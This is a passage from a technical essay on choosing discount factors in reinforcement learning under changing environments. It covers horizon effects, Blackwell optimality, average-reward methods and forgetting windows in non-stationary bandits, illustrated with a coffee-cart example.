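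If earlier actions do affect W, the equivalence fails. Suppose the agent can have 5 now or 10 in 50 steps. If the change would destroy the later reward, that reward is worth 10 × 0.9702⁵⁰, or about 2.2, and the agent should take the 5. If the reward would survive the change, it is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05, and the agent should wait, even though the chance of a change is the same. If the change would destroy only part of the reward, waiting is better as long as at least 73 per cent of the reward would survive.

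The cart's decision can flip in the same way. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each day that the city will permanently close the street to carts. With a discount factor of 0.9702, staying at the old pitch is worth 3,356 and moving is worth 3,113, so the cart should stay. Now suppose the 2 per cent chance is of a new shopping centre opening instead, which would permanently cut takings at every pitch by a third but leave the cart's regular customers loyal. After the change, an established cart at the new pitch would be worth 8,000, and a cart still at the old pitch 7,272. Moving today is then worth 8,309, and waiting until the change before moving is worth 8,187. A program that treated the chance of the shopping centre opening as an extra discount would choose to wait, which is worth 122 less than moving today.

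The loss is small because the cart's position at the time of the change makes little difference afterwards. If W differs by at most D between any two states, planning with γ(1−h) loses at most γhD/(1−γ(1−h)), or about 0.66D here. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) explains that D is likely to be small when the new regime mixes quickly, because the state in which the agent enters it soon stops mattering. Treating the risk of change as a discount is then nearly correct, even though the agent continues to act after the change.

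Treating the risk of change as a discount rate can be badly wrong when the agent builds up something that it will need after the change. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a firm that pays dividends out of its cash and goes bankrupt if the cash runs out. Its profitability and the volatility of its cash flow switch at random between two regimes, but its cash carries over. In each regime, the firm pays out any cash above a certain threshold. If the risk of a switch worked like a higher discount rate, more frequent switching should make the firm less patient and lower both thresholds. In their simulations, more frequent switching could raise a threshold over one part of the range and lower it over another, and it could change which regime had the higher threshold. A firm that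 expects bad times has a reason to keep more cash, because it may need the cash to survive them.

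## When does shortening the horizon do harm?

Shortening the horizon does harm when an action has an important effect that arrives late. The effect may be a benefit, such as being ready for a change, or a loss that the agent can no longer avoid by the time it arrives.

### Preparing for a foreseeable change

Suppose an agent knows that conditions will change in 60 steps. It can give up 1 unit of reward today, but not later, to fill a store that will yield 3 units after the change. At γ = 0.99, those 3 units are worth 3 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 1.64 today, so the agent fills the store. At γ = 0.95, they are worth 0.14, so the agent does not prepare. The agent fills the store only if γ is above about 0.982. At γ = 0.95, the store would have to yield nearly 22 units for the agent to fill it.

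If the agent could fill the store at the same price at any time before the change, it would wait until the last step to do so, whether γ was 0.99 or 0.95. A short horizon does harm when preparation has to start early, such as when a coffee cart needs twenty days to build up regular customers.

Besides a long horizon, the agent needs a model that includes the change and correctly values what the agent will own afterwards. An agent that plans with a snapshot model leaves the store empty at every γ.

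### Delayed costs and irreversible actions

Suppose a supplier offers the cart's owner 300 today for signing a permanent contract that will raise the cart's costs by 10 a day from day 60. At γ = 0.99 the extra costs have a present value of 547, so the program should refuse. At γ = 0.95 their present value is only 9, so the program signs, which is a loss of 247 to an owner who evaluates with 0.99. On day 60 the same program would pay up to 200 to get out of the contract. If it could cancel for free then, signing would have done no harm.

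Drift doesn't change this unless it affects the contract. The chance that the supplier will go bankrupt and release the cart is a good reason to give the later costs less weight, but a decline in office workers on the street is not.

The same thing happens when an agent has to accept a one-time loss to reach a better long-run position. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) compares steady states that a controlled system could settle in. If there is no discounting and the controller can steer the system anywhere, moving to the better steady state is always worthwhile given enough time. With discounting, the later gains may never make up for the loss from moving, so a cart with a γ below about 0.98 stays at its old pitch forever.

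A slightly longer horizon can also be worse than a very short one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example that includes these two options:

| Option | Now | Next step | Step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −8 |

Suppose that, compared with policy A, policy B loses 1 immediately, gains 6 one step later and loses 8 the step after that. An agent choosing between them prefers A if γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and B if γ is in between. With γ = 0.4, it chooses B because it discounts the loss of 8 to 1.28 but the gain of 6 only to 2.4, which is enough to cover both losses. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can alternate any number of times as γ rises. A designer who lowers γ a little therefore can't assume that the agent will do only a little worse.

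### Exploration

Trying an unfamiliar action usually reduces reward now, and any benefit comes later. Suppose a street vendor would lose 20 in takings by trying an unknown pitch for a day, with a 10 per cent chance of finding that it earns 10 a day more than the best known one. If the street never changes, the expected discounted gain, before subtracting the lost takings, is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.9, so only a vendor with the longer horizon should try it.

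Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each day that a change makes the discovery worthless. The trial is then worth about 33 at γ = 0.99, still more than it costs. The agent also has to keep exploring, because its discoveries last only 50 days on average. An agent with γ = 0.9 never explores in either case, so it won't find out when another pitch has improved.

A changing environment calls for more exploration only if discoveries stay useful long enough to make up for the reward lost in finding them, and frequent changes shorten that time. If changes come more often than about every 26 days, the trial isn't worthwhile even at γ = 0.99.

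### Keeping a system stable

In control engineering, the aim is often to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. The controller minimises a discounted sum of penalties, which grow with the system's distance from the target and with the effort used to correct it. If γ is too low, the controller that minimises this sum can let the system move further and further from the target.

*discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) gives a small example, which it credits to Postoyan and colleagues. If the system is at distance x from the target and the controller applies a correction u, the next distance is 2x + u and the cost of the step is x² + u². Without correction the distance doubles at every step. A correction costs something now but reduces the distance only from the next step onwards, so a controller with γ = 0 never makes one. For any γ, the optimal controller multiplies the distance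 by a fixed number at each step:

| γ | Distance after one step, as a multiple of the distance before |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 |

The system returns to its target only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3, its distance from the target grows about a hundredfold in 60 steps. The discounted cost is still finite because the discount weights shrink faster than the squared distance grows.

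The Bellman equation shows why a γ close to 1 prevents this. Let V(x) be the lowest discounted cost from state x, and let c be the cost of the current step. Then V(x) = c + γV(x′), so V falls from one step to the next exactly when

c > (1−γ)V(x)

If c is always at least a fixed share of V(x), a γ close enough to 1 satisfies this condition everywhere, and the system keeps getting closer to its target. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for general nonlinear systems. For any starting distance and any required final closeness to the target, some γ below 1 is high enough. The proof assumes that the controller can influence the system sufficiently and that the costs show when the system is off target.

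Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs*, give a condition that a designer can check without knowing V exactly:

γ > 1 − a/b

In the simplest case, each step costs at least *a* times some measure of the distance from the target, and the lowest total cost is at most *b* times that measure. In one example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.4, so any γ above 17/22 (about 0.77) is enough.

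Such conditions are sufficient but often stricter than necessary. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems with quadratic costs and reviews a common test, which requires (1−γ)V(x) to be less than the part of the current cost that comes from distance alone. In the doubling example, this test guarantees stability only for γ above 0.75. A less strict test that the paper proposes gives the true threshold of 1/3.

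Another example is a system that becomes unstable only when the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. Without control, the system would settle at its target. With γ in that range, the controller makes corrections that look worthwhile over the next step or so but later drive the system away from the target.

Drift can raise the threshold above the γ of a controller with a short horizon. If the cost of corrections in the doubling example rises tenfold, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.48. A controller with γ = 0.4 that recalculates its corrections for the new cost would no longer stabilise the system, but one with γ = 0.99 would. Benahmed and colleagues extend the stability results to systems and costs that change over time by adding a clock to the state, but the controller has to know how the system and costs will change. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic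 Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to systems with random disturbances, where the state is guaranteed to keep returning to a region around the target.

### The Blackwell discount factor

The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest γ above which the optimal policy no longer changes. It is named after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that in a fixed MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik defined the factor and proved that it always exists in such an MDP.

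The proof compares policies in pairs. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies have equal values either for every γ or for only finitely many. There are finitely many pairs, so above some γ less than 1 the ranking of the policies no longer changes. For the choice between the cart's two pitches, moving is better when γ²⁰ is above 2/3, so the Blackwell discount factor is about 0.98.

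No single γ is high enough for every MDP. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples with n states in which the effective horizon has to be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about 1,000 steps for 30 states and a million for 60. Upper limits on the γ needed also exist, but only for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are rational numbers of limited size.

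*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) uses this idea to define a myopic discount factor. People usually call an agent myopic if its γ is 0. Denis applies the word to any γ below the level at which the far-sighted policy becomes and remains optimal, so even 0.99 can be myopic.

In Denis's example, an agent can either stay where it is and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays if ε is greater than γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, γ has to be above 0.955 for the agent to walk when the better place is 100 steps away, and above 0.995 when it is 1,000 steps away. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can choose a high enough γ. Denis proves that if any one of the three is unknown, every γ is too low for some MDP that fits what the designer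 knows.

A γ just above the threshold may not help a learner either, because the two policies have almost the same value. Denis tested an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability. When γ exceeded the threshold of about 0.847 by less than 10⁻¹⁰, all five runs ended with the policy that takes the small reward, after about 26 billion steps. With γ = 0.85, all five found the better policy but needed about 100 billion steps.

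A γ that is myopic by Denis's definition is still the right one for an owner whose evaluation discount is equally low.

### What remains of the idea when the MDP changes?

A small change in the environment can cause a large change in a snapshot's Blackwell discount factor. The table shows this for the choice between the cart's pitches as takings at the new one decline. The old pitch still earns 100 a day, and the takings in each row are assumed to be permanent.

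| Takings of an established cart at the new pitch | Blackwell discount factor | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.980 | 50 days |
| 110 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| 105 | 0.994 | 170 days |
| 101 | 0.9988 | 810 days |
| 100 or less | 0 | 1 day |

As the advantage of moving shrinks, the agent needs a longer horizon for moving to be the better choice. Once the advantage is gone, staying is best at every γ. Just before that point, moving is best under the snapshot only if the horizon is several years long, and further decline would soon make the move a mistake. A designer who kept raising γ to match the snapshot's threshold would rely more on the forecast as it became less reliable.

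If the environment switches among a few known regimes, one might use the highest of their Blackwell discount factors. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with language models that solve mathematics problems. They treat each problem as a separate MDP and discount the reward to encourage shorter reasoning. For any finite set of problems, a γ above the highest of their Blackwell factors is high enough for all of them.

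But none of their problems changes into another partway through, as regimes do. In the store example, an agent that expected the first regime to last forever would leave the store empty at every γ. In the second regime, it is too late to fill the store, so the agent has nothing to decide. The Blackwell discount factor is 0 in each regime taken alone but about 0.982 for the whole problem, because only the switch gives the agent a reason to look far ahead.

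If a finite set of states can capture everything that changes, such as the position in a yearly cycle, the problem is a fixed finite MDP and has a Blackwell discount factor. If the changes never repeat, it may not have one. Suppose that on day n an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 after n more days. Waiting is better on day 10 if γ is above 0.933, on day 100 if above 0.9931 and on day 1,000 if above 0.9993, so any fixed γ below 1 eventually becomes too low to favor waiting.

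The factor may not exist if the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some set and plans for the worst case. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that it still exists if, for each state and action, the set is a shape with finitely many corners. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves that for some other sets no policy is optimal for all γ close to 1, although one policy comes within any chosen margin of optimal once γ is high enough.

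### Long horizons also fail in practice

All of these arguments assume that the agent can find the best policy for its γ. Deep reinforcement learning often can't do this at a long horizon, partly because estimation errors grow with it. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop for up to 1,000 steps and judged it on its undiscounted total reward. They compared a standard algorithm with a version that used altered rewards. The table gives average scores over five runs:

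| γ | Effective horizon | Ordinary rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 steps | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | Whole run | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With ordinary rewards, the score was highest at γ = 0.99, even though the robot's real objective had no discount. Tessler and Mannor suspect that noise in training the neural networks causes the decline at higher values. The decline is a serious objection to setting γ as high as the objective requires.

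The robot experiment is a weaker argument for a short horizon. The difference in score between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.995 is smaller than the variation between runs, so raising γ clearly lowers the score only at γ = 1. That drop was 54 per cent, while lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the score by 84 per cent. The robot's environment also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show which γ would work best in a changing environment.

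### Altering rewards so that a short horizon is enough

Tessler and Mannor's altered rewards let an agent plan with a low γ and still pursue a long-term goal. The idea is to pay the agent early for reaching a good position. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount, γ the lower planning discount and V\*(s′) the best value of the next state at the evaluation discount. The altered reward is

r̃ = r + (γₑ − γ)V\*(s′)

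When the agent adds γV\*(s′) to this in the Bellman equation, it gets r + γₑV\*(s′), the same total that an agent planning with γₑ would get. In the store example, with γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the agent receives a bonus of 4 per cent of the store's value at every step until the payment. The bonus rises from 0.07 at the start to 0.12 just before the change. With the bonus, filling the store is worth 1.64 to the agent instead of 0.14, so the agent fills it.

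The bonus depends on how many steps remain. Tessler and Mannor note that altered rewards must in general depend on time, even if the original rewards don't.

A designer who already knew V\* would not need the agent to plan, so Tessler and Mannor have a neural network learn the altered rewards during training. The network compares recorded stretches of up to 100 steps and adjusts the rewards so that a stretch with a higher real total also has a higher discounted total. The altered rewards improved the average score at every γ up to 0.995, and γ = 0.98 with altered rewards did nearly as well as γ = 0.99 with ordinary ones. They did not help at γ = 1, where a short horizon was not the cause of failure.

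Tessler and Mannor suggest reusing the learned rewards in later training, but this is safe only while the task stays the same. Suppose the store's expected payment falls from 3 to 1. Filling it is now worth 0.55 to an owner who uses a discount factor of 0.99, less than the 1 it costs. If nobody updates the bonuses, they are still worth 1.50 to the agent, and the real payment adds only 0.05. The agent still fills the store, and the fall in the real payment hardly affects its decision because its horizon is so short. The designer or the learning algorithm has to forecast the payment 60 steps ahead and revise the bonuses whenever that forecast changes.

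## Is it better not to discount at all?

In a task that never ends, an agent can maximise its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. This removes the need to choose γ, and there is a good case for it if the environment stays the same. But a long-run average depends on how the environment behaves forever, so in a changing environment it may mislead the agent or not exist.

### How an agent learns without a discount factor

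A policy's average reward is the limit of its mean reward over n steps as n goes to infinity. A coffee cart that stays at the old pitch averages 100 a day. One that moves to the new pitch averages 120, because its twenty lean days don't change the limit, and even twenty thousand wouldn't.

The program can't decide when to move from the average alone, since moving today and moving in ten years both average 120. Average-reward algorithms therefore also estimate each state's differential value, which is the total by which rewards from that state onward exceed or fall short of the average. A newly arrived cart earns 60 a day less than the average for twenty days, so its differential value is −1,200. Waiting a day before moving lowers the total by another 20, so the program moves today.

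The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = expected value of [ r − r̄ + V(s′) ]

where r̄ is the average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, show that Q-learning needs only a small change to fit this equation. It subtracts an estimate of r̄ from each reward and leaves out γ.

They recommend average reward mainly for environments in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. In other environments, the average leaves out any reward the agent collects before its behaviour settles into a long-run pattern. If a task ends in a state that gives no reward, every policy has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this by treating each ending as a restart. On two such tasks, their average-reward learner reached the same result as a learner that maximised total reward, but faster.

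### The argument that discounted values can't rank policies

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting in tasks that never end. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Such a policy always exists in a fixed MDP, and an agent with a separate table entry for each state can represent it. Most large-scale agents use function approximation, which replaces the table with a neural network or some other compact formula. These agents can represent only some policies, and often none of those policies is best in every state.

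Suppose the cart's program is so simple that it has to choose the same pitch every day. Old customers stay loyal, and γ is 0.9:

| Policy | Value for a cart at the old pitch | Value for an established cart at the new pitch | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the old pitch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Always the new pitch | 673 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Stay wherever the cart is | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100 or 120 |

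The third policy is best in both states, but the program can't represent it. Each of the other two has the higher discounted value in one state, so the discounted values don't rank them.

A designer could rank them by averaging the values over states, which requires a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues consider weighting states by how often the agent visits them under the policy. If the agent's state follows this long-run distribution today, it will also follow it tomorrow and on every later day. Every future reward then has the expected value r̄, and the weighted average of the discounted values is

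r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ)

Dividing by 1−γ doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first at every γ. On this view, γ can be a setting of the algorithm but not part of the goal.

Ordinary discounted algorithms still don't maximise average reward, because they compare actions one state at a time. At γ = 0.9, tabular Q-learning would leave the cart at the old pitch. In a fixed finite MDP, maximising discounted reward with γ above the Blackwell discount factor would also maximise average reward, but Naik and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't know its value and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

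Two later papers, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), adopt the argument. The pricing paper also states that average reward requires ergodicity, which means that under every policy, the long-run share of time in each state does not depend on where the agent starts. The policy of keeping the cart in place violates this condition, so its average reward depends on the starting state, as discounted values do.

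### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) does this, scoring each policy by its expected discounted value from a fixed distribution of starting states. Because each policy has a single score, discounted reinforcement learning becomes an optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues reject this weighting because it gives too much importance to the start of an endless task, and the agent may never see its starting states again.

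Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the owner wants. If the cart is at the old pitch and its owner really does discount the future with a factor of 0.9, always choosing the old pitch is the better of the two available policies. The value of being established at the new pitch is irrelevant because the cart isn't there. If the owner cares equally about all future days, ranking that policy higher is a mistake. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when it reflects something real, such as an interest rate or a risk that the process will end, and artificial when the designer adds it for convenience. Naik and colleagues have a strong case only against artificial discounting.

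Discounting can be useful even when the goal is to maximize undiscounted reward. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) studies algorithms that adjust a policy step by step to increase this reward, but use discounted values to choose the direction of each adjustment. The resulting bias has an upper bound proportional to 1−γ, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound ten times smaller. Zhang and Laroche add that the discount affects how hard the values are to represent, as well as trading bias against noise. In Dewanto and Gallagher's grid-navigation test, a γ of about 0.83 was high enough for the best average reward, and Q-learning reached it faster with γ near 0.83 than with γ close to 1.

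*Reward Centering* (2024) combines the two approaches by keeping γ but subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. At γ = 0.99, an established cart at the new pitch has a value of 12,000 and a new arrival has a value of 10,907. Subtracting 120 from each day's takings changes these values to 0 and −1,093. The difference between them is the same, but the learner no longer has to estimate the large constant they shared. Centering helped substantially at common discount factors, and helped more as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that it improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

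Centering should also help with one kind of drift. If takings fall permanently by 10 a day on the whole street, an ordinary learner with a γ of 0.99 has to lower every value by 1,000, while a centered learner mainly has to lower its estimate of the average by 10. However, in the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) notes that the changing estimate adds non-stationarity and suggests adapting the step size to it.

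### When the long-run average doesn't exist

Naik and colleagues consider only fixed MDPs and policies that don't change over time, and Dewanto and Gallagher also assume fixed dynamics and rewards. In his lecture, Naik treats non-stationarity separately from whether a task ends. But if the environment keeps changing, the mean reward may never converge.

Hutter gives an example with rewards of 1 and 0 in blocks that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The average so far is 0.71 after 7 steps, 0.33 after 15, 0.68 after 31 and 0.33 after 63. It swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, because each new block is longer than all the earlier ones together. An algorithm that estimates r̄ from all past rewards would never converge.

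*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by defining the long-run average as a limit inferior, which is the lowest level that the running average keeps approaching. This always exists for bounded rewards and is 1/3 here. But under this definition a policy's value depends on its worst periods, so a steady reward of 0.4 would count as better than Hutter's sequence even though the sequence is repeatedly far ahead.

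The discounted sum exists at every step for any bounded rewards and any γ below 1, but it isn't necessarily stable. We can multiply it by 1−γ so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. The result is close to 1 at the start of a long block of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long block of 0s.

### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter compares the two measures for any sequence of bounded rewards, without assuming an MDP. The discount weights only have to never increase and have a finite sum. The horizon at a given age is the total remaining weight divided by the weight of the present reward, which equals 1/(1−γ) when γ is fixed.

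Hutter proves that if the running average and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same limit. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, convergence of the average guarantees convergence of the discounted value. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value guarantees convergence of the average. Weights close to 1/t² give a horizon proportional to age, so either both measures converge or neither does.

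| Rewards | Running average | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Discounted value, horizon equal to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Settles at 1/2 | Alternates between 0.497 and 0.503 | Settles at 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | Settles at 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Settles at 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |

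The dividing line is proportional growth because whether each value settles depends on the length of the blocks. A running average settles only if each new block is short compared with the agent's age, while a discounted value settles only if each block is short compared with the horizon. These conditions are the same when the horizon is proportional to age. If the horizon grows slightly faster, roughly as the age times its natural logarithm (about 460 steps at age 100), even the doubling blocks eventually average out and the discounted value settles at 1/2.

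These theorems compare two ways of scoring the same rewards, but they don't show that an agent maximising one score also maximises the other. For example, with γ = 0.9, the discounted value multiplied by 1−γ eventually settles at 120 for a cart that moves and 100 for one that stays, the same as the averages. On the day of the decision, however, this scaled value is 67 for moving and 100 for staying, so the program stays.

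### What does a growing horizon assume about the world?

Hutter recommends weights of 1/t² because the designer doesn't have to choose a timescale in advance, and suggests that people also rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. Using these weights means assuming that what the agent has learned will remain useful for about as long again as it has been learning. That is plausible in a fixed environment, where the agent's data keep accumulating. Even there, the bound on planning loss by Jiang and colleagues was lowest, in a small example, at a planning horizon that grew more slowly, with the square root of the amount of data.

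Under steady drift, setting the horizon equal to the agent's age produces larger errors as the agent gets older. Suppose an agent takes a snapshot when the reward is 1, and the reward then falls by 0.001 per step until it reaches 0. With γ = 0.99, the snapshot overestimates the value by 9.9 per cent of the largest possible value, whatever the agent's age. With a horizon equal to its age, the error is about 24 per cent at age 100, 69 per cent at age 1,000 and 95 per cent at age 10,000. An agent that maximises the snapshot's average reward has an unlimited horizon, so it expects a reward of 1 per step forever, although the true long-run average is 0.

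Repeated regime changes are less of a problem if the agent's model includes them. If regimes last 50 steps on average, an agent aged 1,000 plans over about twenty of them, and good and bad regimes partly cancel out. With a snapshot model, the agent plans as if the current regime will last about twenty times longer than average. The agent could reset its age to zero after each change, but this would make it time-inconsistent, because Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires each discount weight to stay attached to a fixed date.

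Fixed discounting also allows guarantees outside MDPs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent whose discounted value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable, even if rewards depend on the entire history. The agent's set of candidate predictors must include the correct one for its own future returns, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows how the environment will change. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve from its present situation, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost for good.

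### How mixing can replace discounting

Without discounting, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation doesn't always bring different value estimates closer together. An environment that mixes quickly can ensure that it does. Suppose that, whatever the current state and action, the next state is drawn from the same fixed distribution with probability β. Each round of updates then shrinks the difference between two estimates by at least a fraction β, ignoring any constant offset. Discounting with γ = 1−β guarantees the same rate, but here the agent's influence on the future fades because of the environment itself.

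Many environments don't mix under every policy. Roger and colleagues therefore start from a reference policy that is known to mix within m steps and penalise the learner for departing from it. The learner then takes every action with at least a share κ of the probability that the reference policy gives it. Over m rounds, disagreement shrinks at least by the factor

1 − βκ^(m−1)

where β now refers to m steps of the reference policy. For example, if β is 0.5 and m is 3, the factor is 0.68 with κ = 0.8 and 0.98 with κ = 0.2. A heavier penalty raises κ and so speeds up learning, but it also pulls the learner further from the best policy. The designer has replaced the choice of γ with another trade-off between speed and bias.

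The choice of reference policy matters too. A policy that chose the cart's pitch by coin toss each morning would have about a one-in-a-million chance of spending the next twenty days at the new pitch, so the program would almost never observe what an established cart earns there. A policy that usually stays put and occasionally moves would be more useful. In simulations, Roger and colleagues found that a strongly mixing reference policy improved learning speed and exploration, especially in environments with severe bottlenecks.

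They also prove how much data is enough to reach a given accuracy. In the simplest case, where mixing takes one step, the bound for a learner that can sample every state and action grows as 1/β⁵, so halving β multiplies it by 32. These guarantees all assume a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. The reference policy must also be able to reach every state from every other, which rules out permanent losses such as a machine breaking beyond repair.

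Undiscounted algorithms for changing environments usually aim to keep dynamic regret low instead of assuming one permanent average. Maximising the current snapshot's average reward may still be reasonable if the environment drifts slowly, but fast mixing alone does not make it safe. Suppose an established cart at the new pitch earned 101 a day instead of 120. An average-reward program would still move the cart there. The cart would build up its customers in twenty days, but it would lose 800 in that time and then gain only 1 a day, so the move would take 820 days to pay for itself. The street would have to stay nearly the same for more than two years.

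## Can an agent forget or forecast instead of shortening its horizon?

An agent can often cope with change better by dropping old data or predicting the change than by giving future rewards less weight. Forgetting helps when the agent's data are out of date, and forecasting helps when the environment will keep changing after the agent has made its plan. But forgetting leaves less data to learn from, and forecasts become less accurate further ahead, so a shorter horizon can still be useful alongside either.

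### How much old data should an agent keep?

Suppose for now that a coffee cart earns a pitch's full takings from its first day there. The program then faces a bandit problem, which is an MDP with a single state. The program's actions, called arms, affect later rewards only through what it learns, so a long horizon matters only for exploration. The program still has to decide how much old data to use, because last winter's takings may be a poor guide to this summer's.

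With a forgetting window of w rounds, the program estimates each arm's reward from only the last w rounds. A short window makes the estimates noisy, and a long one makes them stale. The aim is to choose w for low dynamic regret, which is the reward lost compared with choosing the best arm in every round. Here there are K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the run lasts T rounds. The variation budget B caps the total change over the run, which is the sum of the largest change in any arm's average reward in each round.

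A change can distort the estimates for the next w rounds, so staleness costs at most about wB over the run. If the arms share the window equally, each has w/K observations, and noise costs about √(K/w) per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

wB + T√(K/w)

This is smallest when w = K^(1/3) · (T/2B)^(2/3).

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives the same window without the factor of 2. The regret then grows as (BK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the best possible rate up to logarithms. If takings at two pitches drift by 0.001 of the maximum per day, T/B is 1,000 and the formula above gives a window of 79 days. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long. The formula doesn't include the discount on future rewards.

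The same balance is harder to find when the agent pools data across actions. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) study bandits in which each reward is a weighted sum of an action's features and the weights drift. They report regret that also grows as T^(2/3). But in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Touati and Vincent (2020) found an error in the proof, gave counterexamples, and showed that other papers had repeated the error. Their correction multiplies the staleness term by a factor that grows with √w, so the bound is lowest at a window proportional to √(T/B), and the guaranteed regret rises to order T^(3/4). The calculation for separate arms is unaffected, because the expected average of one arm's recent rewards always lies within the range of its recent means.

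### A discount factor for the past

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule picks the arm with the highest sum of average past reward and a bonus. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer observations, so the agent keeps testing arms it knows little about. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions for environments that change abruptly. Sliding-window UCB counts only the most recent rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of each observation by γ after every round. In both versions, the evidence on a neglected arm shrinks, so its bonus grows until the agent tries it again.

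This γ weights the past, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the length of the agent's memory. If the environment changes C times, the bound on the number of wrong choices has two main terms. Ignoring logarithms, one grows as T(1−γ), because the agent has to retest bad arms as its evidence fades. The other grows as C/(1−γ), because stale data mislead the agent after each change. The terms balance when 1−γ is proportional to √(C/T). For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest

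1 − γ = (1/4)√(C/T)

In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) apply the rule γ = 1 − ¼√(C/T), where C is the number of changes and T is the number of rounds, to a test in which the best of four arms switches 10 times in 2,500 rounds. This gives a γ of 0.984 and a memory of about 63 rounds. The matching rule for a sliding window, 2√(T ln T/C), gives 89 rounds.

It would be a mistake to use this 63-round memory as the planning horizon. Changes come once every 250 rounds on average, a hazard rate of about 0.004. If each change wiped out all future reward, the right discount factor would be 0.996, which gives an effective horizon of 250 steps. If changes came a quarter as often, the horizon would quadruple to 1,000 steps, but the memory would only double to 126 rounds.

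The best γ for discounting past data also depends on the algorithm. Raj and Kalyani's own method counts each arm's successes and failures and multiplies the counts by γ every round. In the same test they set γ to 0.75, which gives a memory of only four rounds. In another test, with abrupt changes, the method's regret was highest at a γ of 0.95, so mild forgetting was worse than none.

### The price of forgetting

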